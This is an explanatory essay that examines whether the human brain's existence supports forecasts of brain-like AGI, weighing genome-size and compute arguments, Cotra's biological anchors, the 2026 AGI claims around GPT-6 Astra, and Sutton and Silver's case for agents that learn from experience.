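# Does the human brain give reason to expect brain-like AI to reach general intelligence?

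## What "brain-like" means and what is being claimed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. Brain-like AGI is AGI whose algorithms use the same main principles of learning and thinking as the human brain, without copying any particular brain. Some researchers expect AGI to take this form, mainly because the brain, a physical system of about 1.4 kilograms, already does what AGI would have to do. Critics reply that AI can succeed without resembling the brain, or that a machine could resemble the brain in many ways and still think badly. The two sides often misunderstand each other because people apply "brain-like" to very different machines and mean different things by AGI.

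### The brain and the large language model

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A neuron receives input from up to thousands of others and fires a spike when that input passes a threshold. The signal reaches the next cell across a junction called a synapse, usually through a chemical. Synapses vary in strength, and experience changes how strong they are. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey of neuroscience and AI, credit the psychologist Donald Hebb with the first account of how this could work, in which the connection between two cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to fire the other.

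The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, a few millimetres thick, with six layers over most of its area. Perception, language, planning and voluntary movement all depend on it. The striatum, which lies beneath it, receives input from most of the cortex and helps select among possible actions. The chemical dopamine adjusts synapses in the striatum according to whether events turn out better or worse than expected. The hippocampus, deep in each temporal lobe, stores new events and places quickly. People who lose it on both sides can still hold a conversation, but they form almost no lasting memories of what happens to them.

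The cerebellum, at the back of the head, holds most of the brain's neurons. It learns from errors to make movements smooth and well timed, and it probably contributes to thinking. The brainstem and the hypothalamus control breathing, heartbeat and temperature, and they produce hunger, thirst and other largely inborn drives.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training begins with random weights and a huge body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came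 next. The error is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks.

Backpropagation then works backwards through the chain and calculates, for every weight w, how much a small change in w would raise or lower the error E. Each weight moves a little way in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The training program repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as math problems, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

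After that the weights normally stay fixed. What a user tells the model stays in its input text, or in notes that the surrounding software saves, while a person's synapses keep changing for life. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that a written scratchpad had gone "unreasonably far" as a form of memory.

### Marr's three levels

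The British neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that one can explain any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to solve it, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery.

Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, which suits a shop because the total should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods. The algorithm may be the one children learn, adding decimal digits from the right and carrying, or it may use binary numbers. The machinery may be gears or transistors. One level can change without the others changing, so two machines can give the same totals with different algorithms and different machinery.

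These levels separate four things that people call brain-like. *Whole-brain emulation* would scan one person's brain and simulate it on a computer, neuron by neuron. It copies the machinery, and a faithful enough copy would also run the brain's algorithm, whether or not anyone understood that algorithm. *Brain-like AGI* belongs to the algorithmic level. Its builders would have to know at least the main principles of how the brain learns and thinks, but they could run the result on ordinary chips.

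*Brain-inspired design* is a much weaker notion, requiring only that at least one feature of the system came from an idea about the brain. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition, qualify. Shankar and colleagues recount that these networks drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery that the visual system processes images in a hierarchy. *Likeness of behaviour* requires only that a machine's output resemble a person's, which leaves most questions about its internal workings open. It does not even guarantee a match at Marr's computational level, since a system may give human-like answers as a by-product of solving some other problem.

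An LLM, for example, writes and argues much as people do, but its first training sets it the problem of predicting text that others wrote, and it is far from obvious that the brain solves the same problem. Its hardware has little in common with neural tissue. It is harder to say whether its algorithm is brain-like. The artificial neuron descends from a model of brain cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, so an LLM is brain-inspired in the loose sense. Shankar and colleagues go further and hold that attention in the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, mirrors processes in the brain. Attention is the step that weighs other words in the text by their relevance to the current one. But engineers developed it to improve machine translation, so researchers mostly pointed out any such likeness afterwards.

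A spiking chip is nearly the reverse, because it has brain-like hardware but can run algorithms that aren't brain-like. Its circuits stay inactive until their input crosses a threshold and then send a pulse, as neurons do, which can save a great deal of energy. Shankar and colleagues' survey includes spiking versions of the transformer and methods that train spiking networks with an approximate form of backpropagation. A chip with brain-like circuits can therefore run a model closely related to an LLM.

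A reinforcement-learning agent, such as a program that learns a video game by trial and error, resembles the brain at the algorithmic level. Many such agents adjust their behaviour based on the difference between predicted and actual reward, and dopamine signals in the striatum appear to carry a similar quantity. Despite this similarity, the agent may be able to play only that game.

### Four claims

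"The brain shows that it can be done" may mean any of four things, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | Content | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Some machine could match human intelligence. | Proof that human thought depends on something no machine can reproduce |
| Sufficiency | A machine that used the brain's main principles would reach general intelligence. | A machine that used them and fell well short |
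| Feasibility | People know those principles, or can find them, and can build a machine that uses them. | Long failure despite serious effort, though this never settles the matter |
| Necessity | Only a machine that used those principles would reach general intelligence. | A single AGI built on other principles |

Few AI researchers dispute the possibility claim. The sufficiency claim depends on what counts as a "main" principle. If the main principles are defined as all those that matter for intelligence, the claim is trivially true and the argument depends entirely on feasibility. The claim becomes a real prediction only when someone lists the principles, and the lists differ. Shankar and colleagues name changeable synapses, sparse communication by spikes and the association of different senses. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) looks for a learning algorithm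 in the cortex instead of copying the brain's machinery, and guesses that human-level AGI could both learn and run on something like a single consumer gaming chip.

Byrnes's essay also shows how easily evidence for the possibility claim can be treated as evidence for the other claims. Byrnes calls the human cortex an "existence proof" that some algorithm can do science and run companies, since people do both. This strongly supports the possibility claim, but the same passage then describes the cortex as an algorithm "waiting to be discovered", and one that "we know can scale to AGI". The brain's success guarantees a machine's success only if the machine captures everything that matters in the brain's algorithm, and an approximation might leave out something essential. The existence of an algorithm in nature also doesn't show that researchers can find it. Byrnes himself writes of the cortex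 that "Nobody knows how it works", after decades of effort and billions of dollars.

Byrnes also predicts that LLMs will never carry out the most ambitious human projects unaided. This is close to the necessity claim, which the cortex cannot establish because one working design does not rule out others. Byrnes gives separate reasons for some of these steps, such as the small size of the genome that has to specify the brain, and acknowledges that the essay does not defend the prediction about LLMs. As an "existence proof", the brain proves much less than the whole chain of claims.

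### What counts as AGI

The sufficiency and necessity claims both depend on what counts as general intelligence, which is disputed. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to Mark Gubrud, a graduate student who in 1997 wrote of systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Most later definitions do not mention the brain. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly used a financial test of at least $100 billion in profits.

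Other definitions come from psychology. Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues compare a system with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57% on their scale. A team at Google DeepMind also lists ten faculties and would require a system to at least match the median adult in every one, so strength in mathematics could not make up for a poor long-term memory. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, thinks the proper measure is how efficiently a system learns new skills.

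All these standards concern what a machine does, not how it does it. Brockman told Stratechery that whether memory sits in the weights, and whether the system is a transformer at all, are "details". On that view, a machine can be AGI even if it resembles the brain only in its behaviour.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra qualified, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He told Stratechery that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. The launch materials made no formal claim, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was declaring AGI, Brockman called it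 a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. He is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Existing tests give conflicting results. On Chollet's ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems on unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, though the organisation behind the benchmark warns that a top score is not proof of AGI. Using the standard of the well-educated adult, the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" (*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has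 declared*, 2026).

Huang had accepted a specific test for AGI in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI in this sense already existed. Kahn reports that Huang also said nobody had required the company to keep its value, and that he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

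Byrnes sets a similar-sounding test but reaches the opposite verdict from Huang. Byrnes expects an AGI to be able to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion in annual revenue, all without human intervention. This would require long, independent management of a real business, whereas Huang's test requires a high valuation at only one moment. Byrnes was writing before Astra, but even Huang's easier test was still unmet in September 2026. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could pass it in theory, but that this remained hypothetical until someone could point to such a company.

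Byrnes's standard for AGI is meant for groups as well as individuals, which answers the objection that hardly any individual person could meet it. Human societies built industries and went to the moon with no outside intelligence assigning them tasks, and he expects groups of AGIs to manage without people in the same way. His standard therefore measures independence over long projects more than the abilities of a typical adult.

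The necessity claim depends on which definition of AGI is used. Astra belongs to OpenAI's GPT line of LLMs, although the company has not published its architecture. If Astra is AGI, a brain-like design was not necessary, unless LLMs share the brain's main principles. Supporters of brain-like AGI could still argue that their machines would learn from less data, cost less or go further. By Byrnes's standard, nobody has built AGI yet, so the necessity claim is still open. Sufficiency and feasibility are unsettled under either definition, because the success of an LLM does not test a machine built on the brain's principles.

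## The case that the brain proves a simple learning algorithm exists

A few writers think the brain supports much more than the possibility claim. They argue that the algorithm behind human intelligence must be general and fairly compact, and that researchers can therefore expect to find it.

Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot handheld computer, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that the whole cortex runs one learning algorithm. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, described the brain in 2015 as a "universal learning machine". Byrnes makes a related case, most fully in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of essays that he revised in 2026. Combined and put as strongly as possible, the argument is:

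1. The brain is a physical object, and it turns experience into skill by a procedure that another machine could carry out.
2. The brain's design fits in a small genome, so the procedure must be compact, and most of what an adult knows must come from learning.
3. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, so the step from an ape's abilities to a person's took little new design.
4. People with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, for which natural selection had not prepared them. The design must therefore be general.
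5. So a compact, general learning algorithm exists, and researchers could find it.

Byrnes calls this algorithm the "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks LLMs lack it and that their developers compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. The first premise amounts to the possibility claim. The others start from well-established facts, but working out what those facts imply takes some care.

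### How much a genome can specify

The human genome is about 3.1 billion letters long. There are four possible letters, so each one carries 2 bits:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 0.78 gigabytes

The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. To record where one synapse leads, a list would have to pick out one neuron among 86 billion, which takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36 bits. A full wiring list would therefore need

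10¹⁴ × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 450,000 gigabytes

This is nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even one bit per synapse, enough to mark it as strong or weak, would take 16,000 genomes. Byrnes points out that the genome also has to specify the rest of the body, including the hair follicles.

So the genome must contain rules for growing types of cell, connecting regions and changing synapses with experience, rather than a list of connections. A large region need not take more rules than a small one. Cannell estimates that the primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons, but a growing brain can build such a region by repeating one pattern.

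The size of the genome limits how much design a person can inherit, but only loosely. Natural selection visibly preserves only about a tenth of the genome. Even if only that tenth matters, it holds about 78 megabytes, as much text as two million lines of code. A program that long could contain a great many special-purpose tricks. A few rules can also generate elaborate circuits, so a small genome doesn't show that the brain starts out blank. The genome also has help, since the egg cell supplies the machinery that reads it and the laws of physics fold its proteins without further instructions. A programmer who wanted the same result in software might have to write some of that out.

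A compact algorithm can still be hard to find. The number of possible programs doubles with every added bit, so there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of just 1,000 bits. Researchers use clues to narrow the search, so their progress depends on how good those clues are, and we can infer little about that from the algorithm's length.

The calculation doesn't favour the brain over the LLM either. One reader objected that the brain is messier than LLMs, yet Byrnes infers from it that intelligence has a core simpler than LLMs. A programmer can define and train a basic transformer in several hundred lines of code. Its weights come from training, much as an adult's synaptic strengths come largely from experience. By this measure, LLMs already have a compact learning algorithm, and the dispute is over whether it is good enough.

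### From chimpanzees to rockets

The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six or seven million years ago. Their genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and each also has stretches that the other lacks. At 2 bits each, the single-letter differences amount to about 9 megabytes, and most of them probably have no effect. The human brain has the same main parts as the chimpanzee's but is about three times as large. Human intelligence probably came from enlarging and adjusting an existing design.

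That makes the last step look short, but it is little evidence about how hard the earlier ones were. A chimpanzee can already see, climb, remember and learn from its companions, and its brain is the product of more than 500 million years of evolution. If most of the difficulty lies in building a chimpanzee, the small change needed afterwards gives engineers little reason for optimism. Arguments from evolution are also subject to selection effects, because only a species that had taken the last step could assess how short it was.

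The fourth premise is the strongest. People learn to fly aircraft, program computers and prove theorems with brains that differ little from those of their Stone Age ancestors, so the human brain must be able to learn far more than natural selection tested. Farming is the weakest example, because hunter-gatherers were already burning land to attract game and encouraging useful plants to grow, as James C. Scott describes in *Against the Grain*. Orbital mechanics is a better example, because nothing comparable prepared people for it.

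But a general learner need not be brain-like. Cannell argued that if the brain is close to a pure universal learner, AGI will very probably be designed much like the brain. A critic replied that Turing machines, cellular automata and the lambda calculus look nothing alike, yet can all compute the same things. There may likewise be several quite different ways to build a general learner.

It is also unclear whether the algorithm has already been discovered. Cannell and Byrnes disagree, although they start from nearly the same premises. Cannell took the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as evidence that simple learning methods on fast hardware were a path to AGI, and perhaps the only one. On that view, engineers already had the main idea in 2015. Byrnes concludes that today's networks belong to the wrong class of algorithm. He points out that neuroscientists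 have dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex's layers do, and that the simulations built on those theories are toy models.

This shows that nobody understands the cortex, but not that the cortex does something LLMs can't do, since engineers might have found an equivalent method without recognising it. Another of Byrnes's readers noted that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well as it does but no better, which suggests that the choice of design matters less than scale. Someone else answered that all of these designs might share a limit that a different approach would not have. We can't tell which of these views is right from the fact that the brain exists.

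### The computation in a human lifetime

If the brain's algorithm exists, people would still need computers powerful enough to run it. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how much is needed.

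The method he trusts most multiplies the number of signals crossing synapses each second by the number of operations needed to model each one. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 signals a second at each, and 1 to 100 operations per signal, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Another method estimates the computation for parts of the visual system that artificial networks can already imitate, then scales that up to the whole brain.

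Physics sets a rough upper limit on how much computing the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. He stresses that there is no consensus on any of this.

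A billion seconds is about 32 years, so by early adulthood a brain has performed roughly

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ gives 10²² to 10²⁶ over the same period.

AI developers now work at this scale. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes his remark that many "used considerably less" and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov commented below it that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

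Most of these models used less than a hundred times the computation in the central estimate for a human lifetime, and less than the top of the range. The amount of computation no longer looks like the main obstacle to brain-like AGI, and other hardware limits, such as memory, may matter more. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed about 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so the program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

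The comparison also leaves out much of what it took to produce either learner. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. A person starts with an evolved brain and inherits what earlier generations worked out. No one could have built a rocket alone. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived, and if each had used 10²⁴ operations, the total would be 10³⁵. A brain-like AGI could shorten the process by reading what people have already worked out, as students do.

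### Lifetime and evolution as yardsticks

How much of that history should count was a central question for Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, drew on Carlsmith's work and used the brain to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

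Cotra's *lifetime anchor* assumes that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child, and so would need about 10²⁴ operations of training before adjustments. Her *evolution anchor* assumes that developers would have to repeat the whole search that produced the human brain. She estimated that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment perform about 10²⁵ operations a second, which adds up to around 10⁴¹ operations over the billion years or so since neurons first appeared.

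The two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷ because the lifetime anchor estimates the compute needed to run a good learning algorithm once, when somebody already has it, while the evolution anchor allows for the compute needed to find the algorithm. The evolution anchor pessimistically assumes that researchers would search no better than natural selection does. The existence proof is consistent with either estimate. Supporters of brain-like AGI usually reason from the lifetime figure, and so assume that insight can replace nearly all of the search.

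Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. Most of the rest went to estimates, based on trends in machine learning, of the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as the brain. These came to 10³⁰ operations or more. Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 Cotra revised it to about 2040.

It is too early to fully judge that forecast, but it now looks too slow. In November 2026, METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra now works, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra commented that the company seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (RSI is recursive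 self-improvement, or AI that improves AI).

One likely error is that Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than five times as much and are far more capable, and Kaplan says that progress in algorithms has been the main cause of the growth in capabilities.

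Training runs have thus stayed much closer to the lifetime anchor than to the estimates that Cotra favoured. This partly vindicates those who thought that a brain's worth of computation would be enough to achieve a lot, but it doesn't support claims about the brain's algorithm, because LLMs gained their abilities by learning from text. GPT-4's training used 20 times the central lifetime figure, yet GPT-4 was not AGI by any of the usual standards. Either the brain does more computation than that figure implies, or it gets more from each operation, as Byrnes believes.

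### Forecasts that the brain does not support

Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI could learn and run on about one gaming graphics card. He expects its training to take at least a thousand times less computation than developers were using for LLMs in 2022, which means no more than about 2 × 10²² operations if GPT-4 is the benchmark.

| Quantity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training brain-like AGI, on Byrnes's forecast | about 2 × 10²² or fewer |
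| A human brain over 10⁹ seconds, using Carlsmith's estimates | 10²⁴ (range 10²² to 10²⁶) |
| Training GPT-4, on Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Training most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | about 10⁴¹ |

The forecast is near the bottom of the range for a human lifetime, so it is possible but optimistic. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than six years to reach 2 × 10²². But Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would finish in a little over three weeks, close to his guess of a couple of weeks.

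Memory may be a bigger problem. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the post in which Byrnes defends his guess, calculates that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would have to move about 10¹⁴ bytes a second. A high-end gaming card manages about 10¹², so the model would need about a hundred of them. One possible answer is that the brain stores much less than 10¹⁴ bytes of information. The commenter replies that circuits that run efficiently seldom store information compactly. Even if the commenter is right, a hundred gaming cards would cost little for an AI company, and many small groups could afford them.

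Byrnes thinks it might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to get from the first brain-like system that looks promising to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects it to take at most two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, puts the comparable research effort at millions of person-years.

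Byrnes argues that an LLM picks up human knowledge early by imitating text, while a brain-like system would have to build its understanding for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go and chess by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to bring such programs to the level of a skilled human and very little more to take them far beyond it. By the time a brain-like system impressed anyone, he argues, its designers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then add neurons, raise the speed and let copies share what they had learned. He sees no obstacle that would keep such a system merely promising for years. If researchers did get stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

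The brain's existence doesn't establish any of this, because it gives only indirect evidence about intelligence above the human level. AlphaZero practised on quick games with exact rules and a clear winner, whereas someone learning to run a company may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. The brain's algorithm might also have a dozen important parts that researchers discover one at a time, each with a modest benefit. Progress would then be gradual even though the finished algorithm was compact.

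The brain also provides no evidence for his estimate of when this kind of AI will arrive, which rests on judgements about the pace of research. In 2025 Byrnes wrote that it would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, between 2030 and 2050, but that nobody really knows. To show how much can change in five years, he points to the time between the first LLMs in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023. He bases the later end of the range on how far researchers seem to be from an answer.

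### Why nobody has found it yet

If such a powerful algorithm exists, somebody should arguably have found it by now, given the enormous profits on offer. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare when so much money is at stake, but he points to good ideas that people overlooked for years, among them wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which moves wood to where the hitter usually meets the ball. He also mentions causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

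These examples show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time. Most are weak parallels, though, because few people were looking for a better suitcase, while the search for the cortex's algorithm has been long and well funded.

A different explanation is that computing power was too expensive until recently. One of Byrnes's readers estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, a rough figure for a human lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025. Many groups have been able to afford repeated experiments at that scale only in the last few years. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's own forecast. Gaming cards were already performing about 10¹³ operations a second by 2017, and a hundred of them could have completed 2 × 10²² operations in under eight months. The less computing power the algorithm needs, the longer researchers have been able to test it, and the stronger the evidence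 from their failure that it isn't easy to find.

The objection is harder to answer if it assumes gradual progress. Researchers will probably have partial, less efficient versions of the algorithm before anyone has the complete one, and they may combine these with LLMs. The algorithm's effects would then appear step by step, with plenty of warning. Byrnes again answers that he can't see what would hold the partial versions back for long.

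His best-known parallel was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof had long carried a $1 million prize, and Byrnes asked why nobody had claimed it. "I guess it's hard," he wrote, adding that the proof might still be simple and that billions of dollars of investment would not necessarily have produced it.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude on November 20, 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. Two independent groups confirmed the next day that the proof is correct, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

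The result supports part of Byrnes's reply, since a proof existed that many of the world's best mathematicians had failed to find in 167 years. It gives less support to his suggestion that the answer to a famous problem may be simple. The Lean proof's length exaggerates how intricate the argument is, because Lean spells out steps that mathematicians would skip, but a rival draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI runs to 900 pages. An earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, may be a clearer parallel. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that this proof used many ideas that people "had toyed with" but had not put together. The main ideas behind the brain's algorithm could likewise be in print already but not yet combined.

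The way Alpöge found the proof counts against another of Byrnes's predictions. Byrnes expects people to discover the brain's algorithm using LLMs only as research tools, like search engines and programming software. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach, and that the model then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Theories of the cortex are much harder to test than proofs, which software such as Lean can check, but an LLM that can contribute this much to mathematics might also help to work out how the cortex learns. That would make brain-like AGI more feasible, but it would also make it harder to believe that LLMs lack whatever matters most in human thought.

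## The case for machines that learn from their own experience

Richard Sutton and David Silver also take nature as a guide, but they start from how animals learn and say little about neurons. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. Silver, his former student, led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind. An animal becomes capable by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. Sutton and Silver think a machine will have to do the same to go well beyond what people already know.

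This argument doesn't depend on a theory of the cortex. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called babies and animals a source of inspiration "but not constraint". He is also less interested than Byrnes in what sets people apart from other animals. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Richard Sutton* about the abilities that took humans to the moon, Sutton answered that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

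### Four features of an experiential agent

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI lost the ability to discover knowledge for itself when the field turned to human text. Earlier reinforcement-learning programs discovered their own strategies but were confined to games and simulators. LLMs can attempt almost any task, but most of what they know comes from people. Silver and Sutton want agents that combine the breadth of LLMs with the earlier programs' ability to discover things for themselves.

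Such an agent would learn from one continuous stream of experience. Most chatbots treat each conversation as a separate episode and carry little over to the next. People's experience continues for years, so they can correct old mistakes and accept a loss today for a distant goal. A health assistant of this kind would track one user's sleep, diet and activity for months and revise its advice based on the results.

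The agent's actions and observations would be grounded, meaning they would connect it to the world directly as well as through conversation. It might run programs, point a telescope or control a robot arm in a laboratory, and observe the effects. Some of this had begun by 2025, when several companies released prototype agents that operated a computer through its ordinary screen and keyboard.

Rewards would also be grounded in consequences. A rater who scores a cake recipe by reading it is guessing how the cake will taste, whereas someone who has eaten the cake can report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton think that relying on such guesses limits how good an agent can become, because it cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They would rather base rewards on heart rates, exam results, measurements of a material's strength, or people's reports of pain and pleasure.

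Finally, the agent could plan in ways that humans don't. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and they warn that a machine imitating human reasoning will inherit its errors. An agent that learned from the thinkers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People gave up such ideas by testing predictions against the world. The agent would do the same with a *world model*, which predicts the result of each possible action. It could compare plans before acting and correct the model whenever a prediction failed.

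### Learning before the final result

An agent that pursues a distant goal needs some way to tell whether today's step was a good one. Sutton's answer, which he published in 1988, is *temporal-difference learning*. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect from each situation s. When it reaches the next situation, s′, it corrects the earlier estimate without waiting for the end:

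new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is any reward that arrived during the step. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now expects.

Suppose the agent values its present situation at 0.5 and makes a move that brings no reward but leads to a situation it values at 1. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the update is:

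0.5 + 0.1 × [0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5] = 0.54

If the same thing happens again, the estimate rises to 0.576, and after many repetitions it approaches 0.9. Situations that lead to this one then rise in value too, so credit for an eventual win spreads back to the early moves that made it likely. Dopamine signals in the brain appear to carry a similar prediction error.

Sutton gave Patel the example of capturing a piece in chess. The capture raises the player's estimated chance of winning, and this rise immediately reinforces the move. Sutton thinks the same process can guide someone who spends ten years building a company, since each sign of progress raises the predicted chance of success.

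A chess program can base its estimates on millions of finished games, but a founder may never have built a company before and has to draw on other experiences. Sutton told Patel that AI has no good general method for carrying over what was learned in this way. Temporal-difference learning can spread a sound judgement to earlier steps, but another part of the agent must make sound judgements possible in unfamiliar situations.

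### OaK and the big world

Sutton's plan for a complete agent is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as walking until one reaches the door. Knowledge, in this scheme, consists of predictions about where options lead. Sutton's abstract in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* specifies that every component learns continually and that each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. The agent keeps forming new abstractions in a cycle of five steps, shown here with a baby's rattle:

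1. It constructs a feature, a pattern worth noticing, such as the sound of the rattle.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that sound happen.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask, such as grasping the rattle and shaking it.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts the situation afterwards.
5. It plans with this model and treats the whole sequence of movements as one step.

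The agent can then build further features from the ones it has, which lets it plan over longer periods. In a lecture at MIT, Sutton showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and said the baby was setting itself problems that nobody had built in. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he thought the core of such an architecture might fit in about five pages of code, an even bolder version of the hope for a compact algorithm. But he also said he had no large-scale examples of OaK to show, mainly because neural networks still can't reliably learn continually.

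Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that agents must never stop learning because of what they call the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. This is true if only because the world contains other agents, and two equally large minds could not model each other completely. Every agent must therefore approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. A new employee, for example, has to learn what particular clients want, which no training course could have covered completely.

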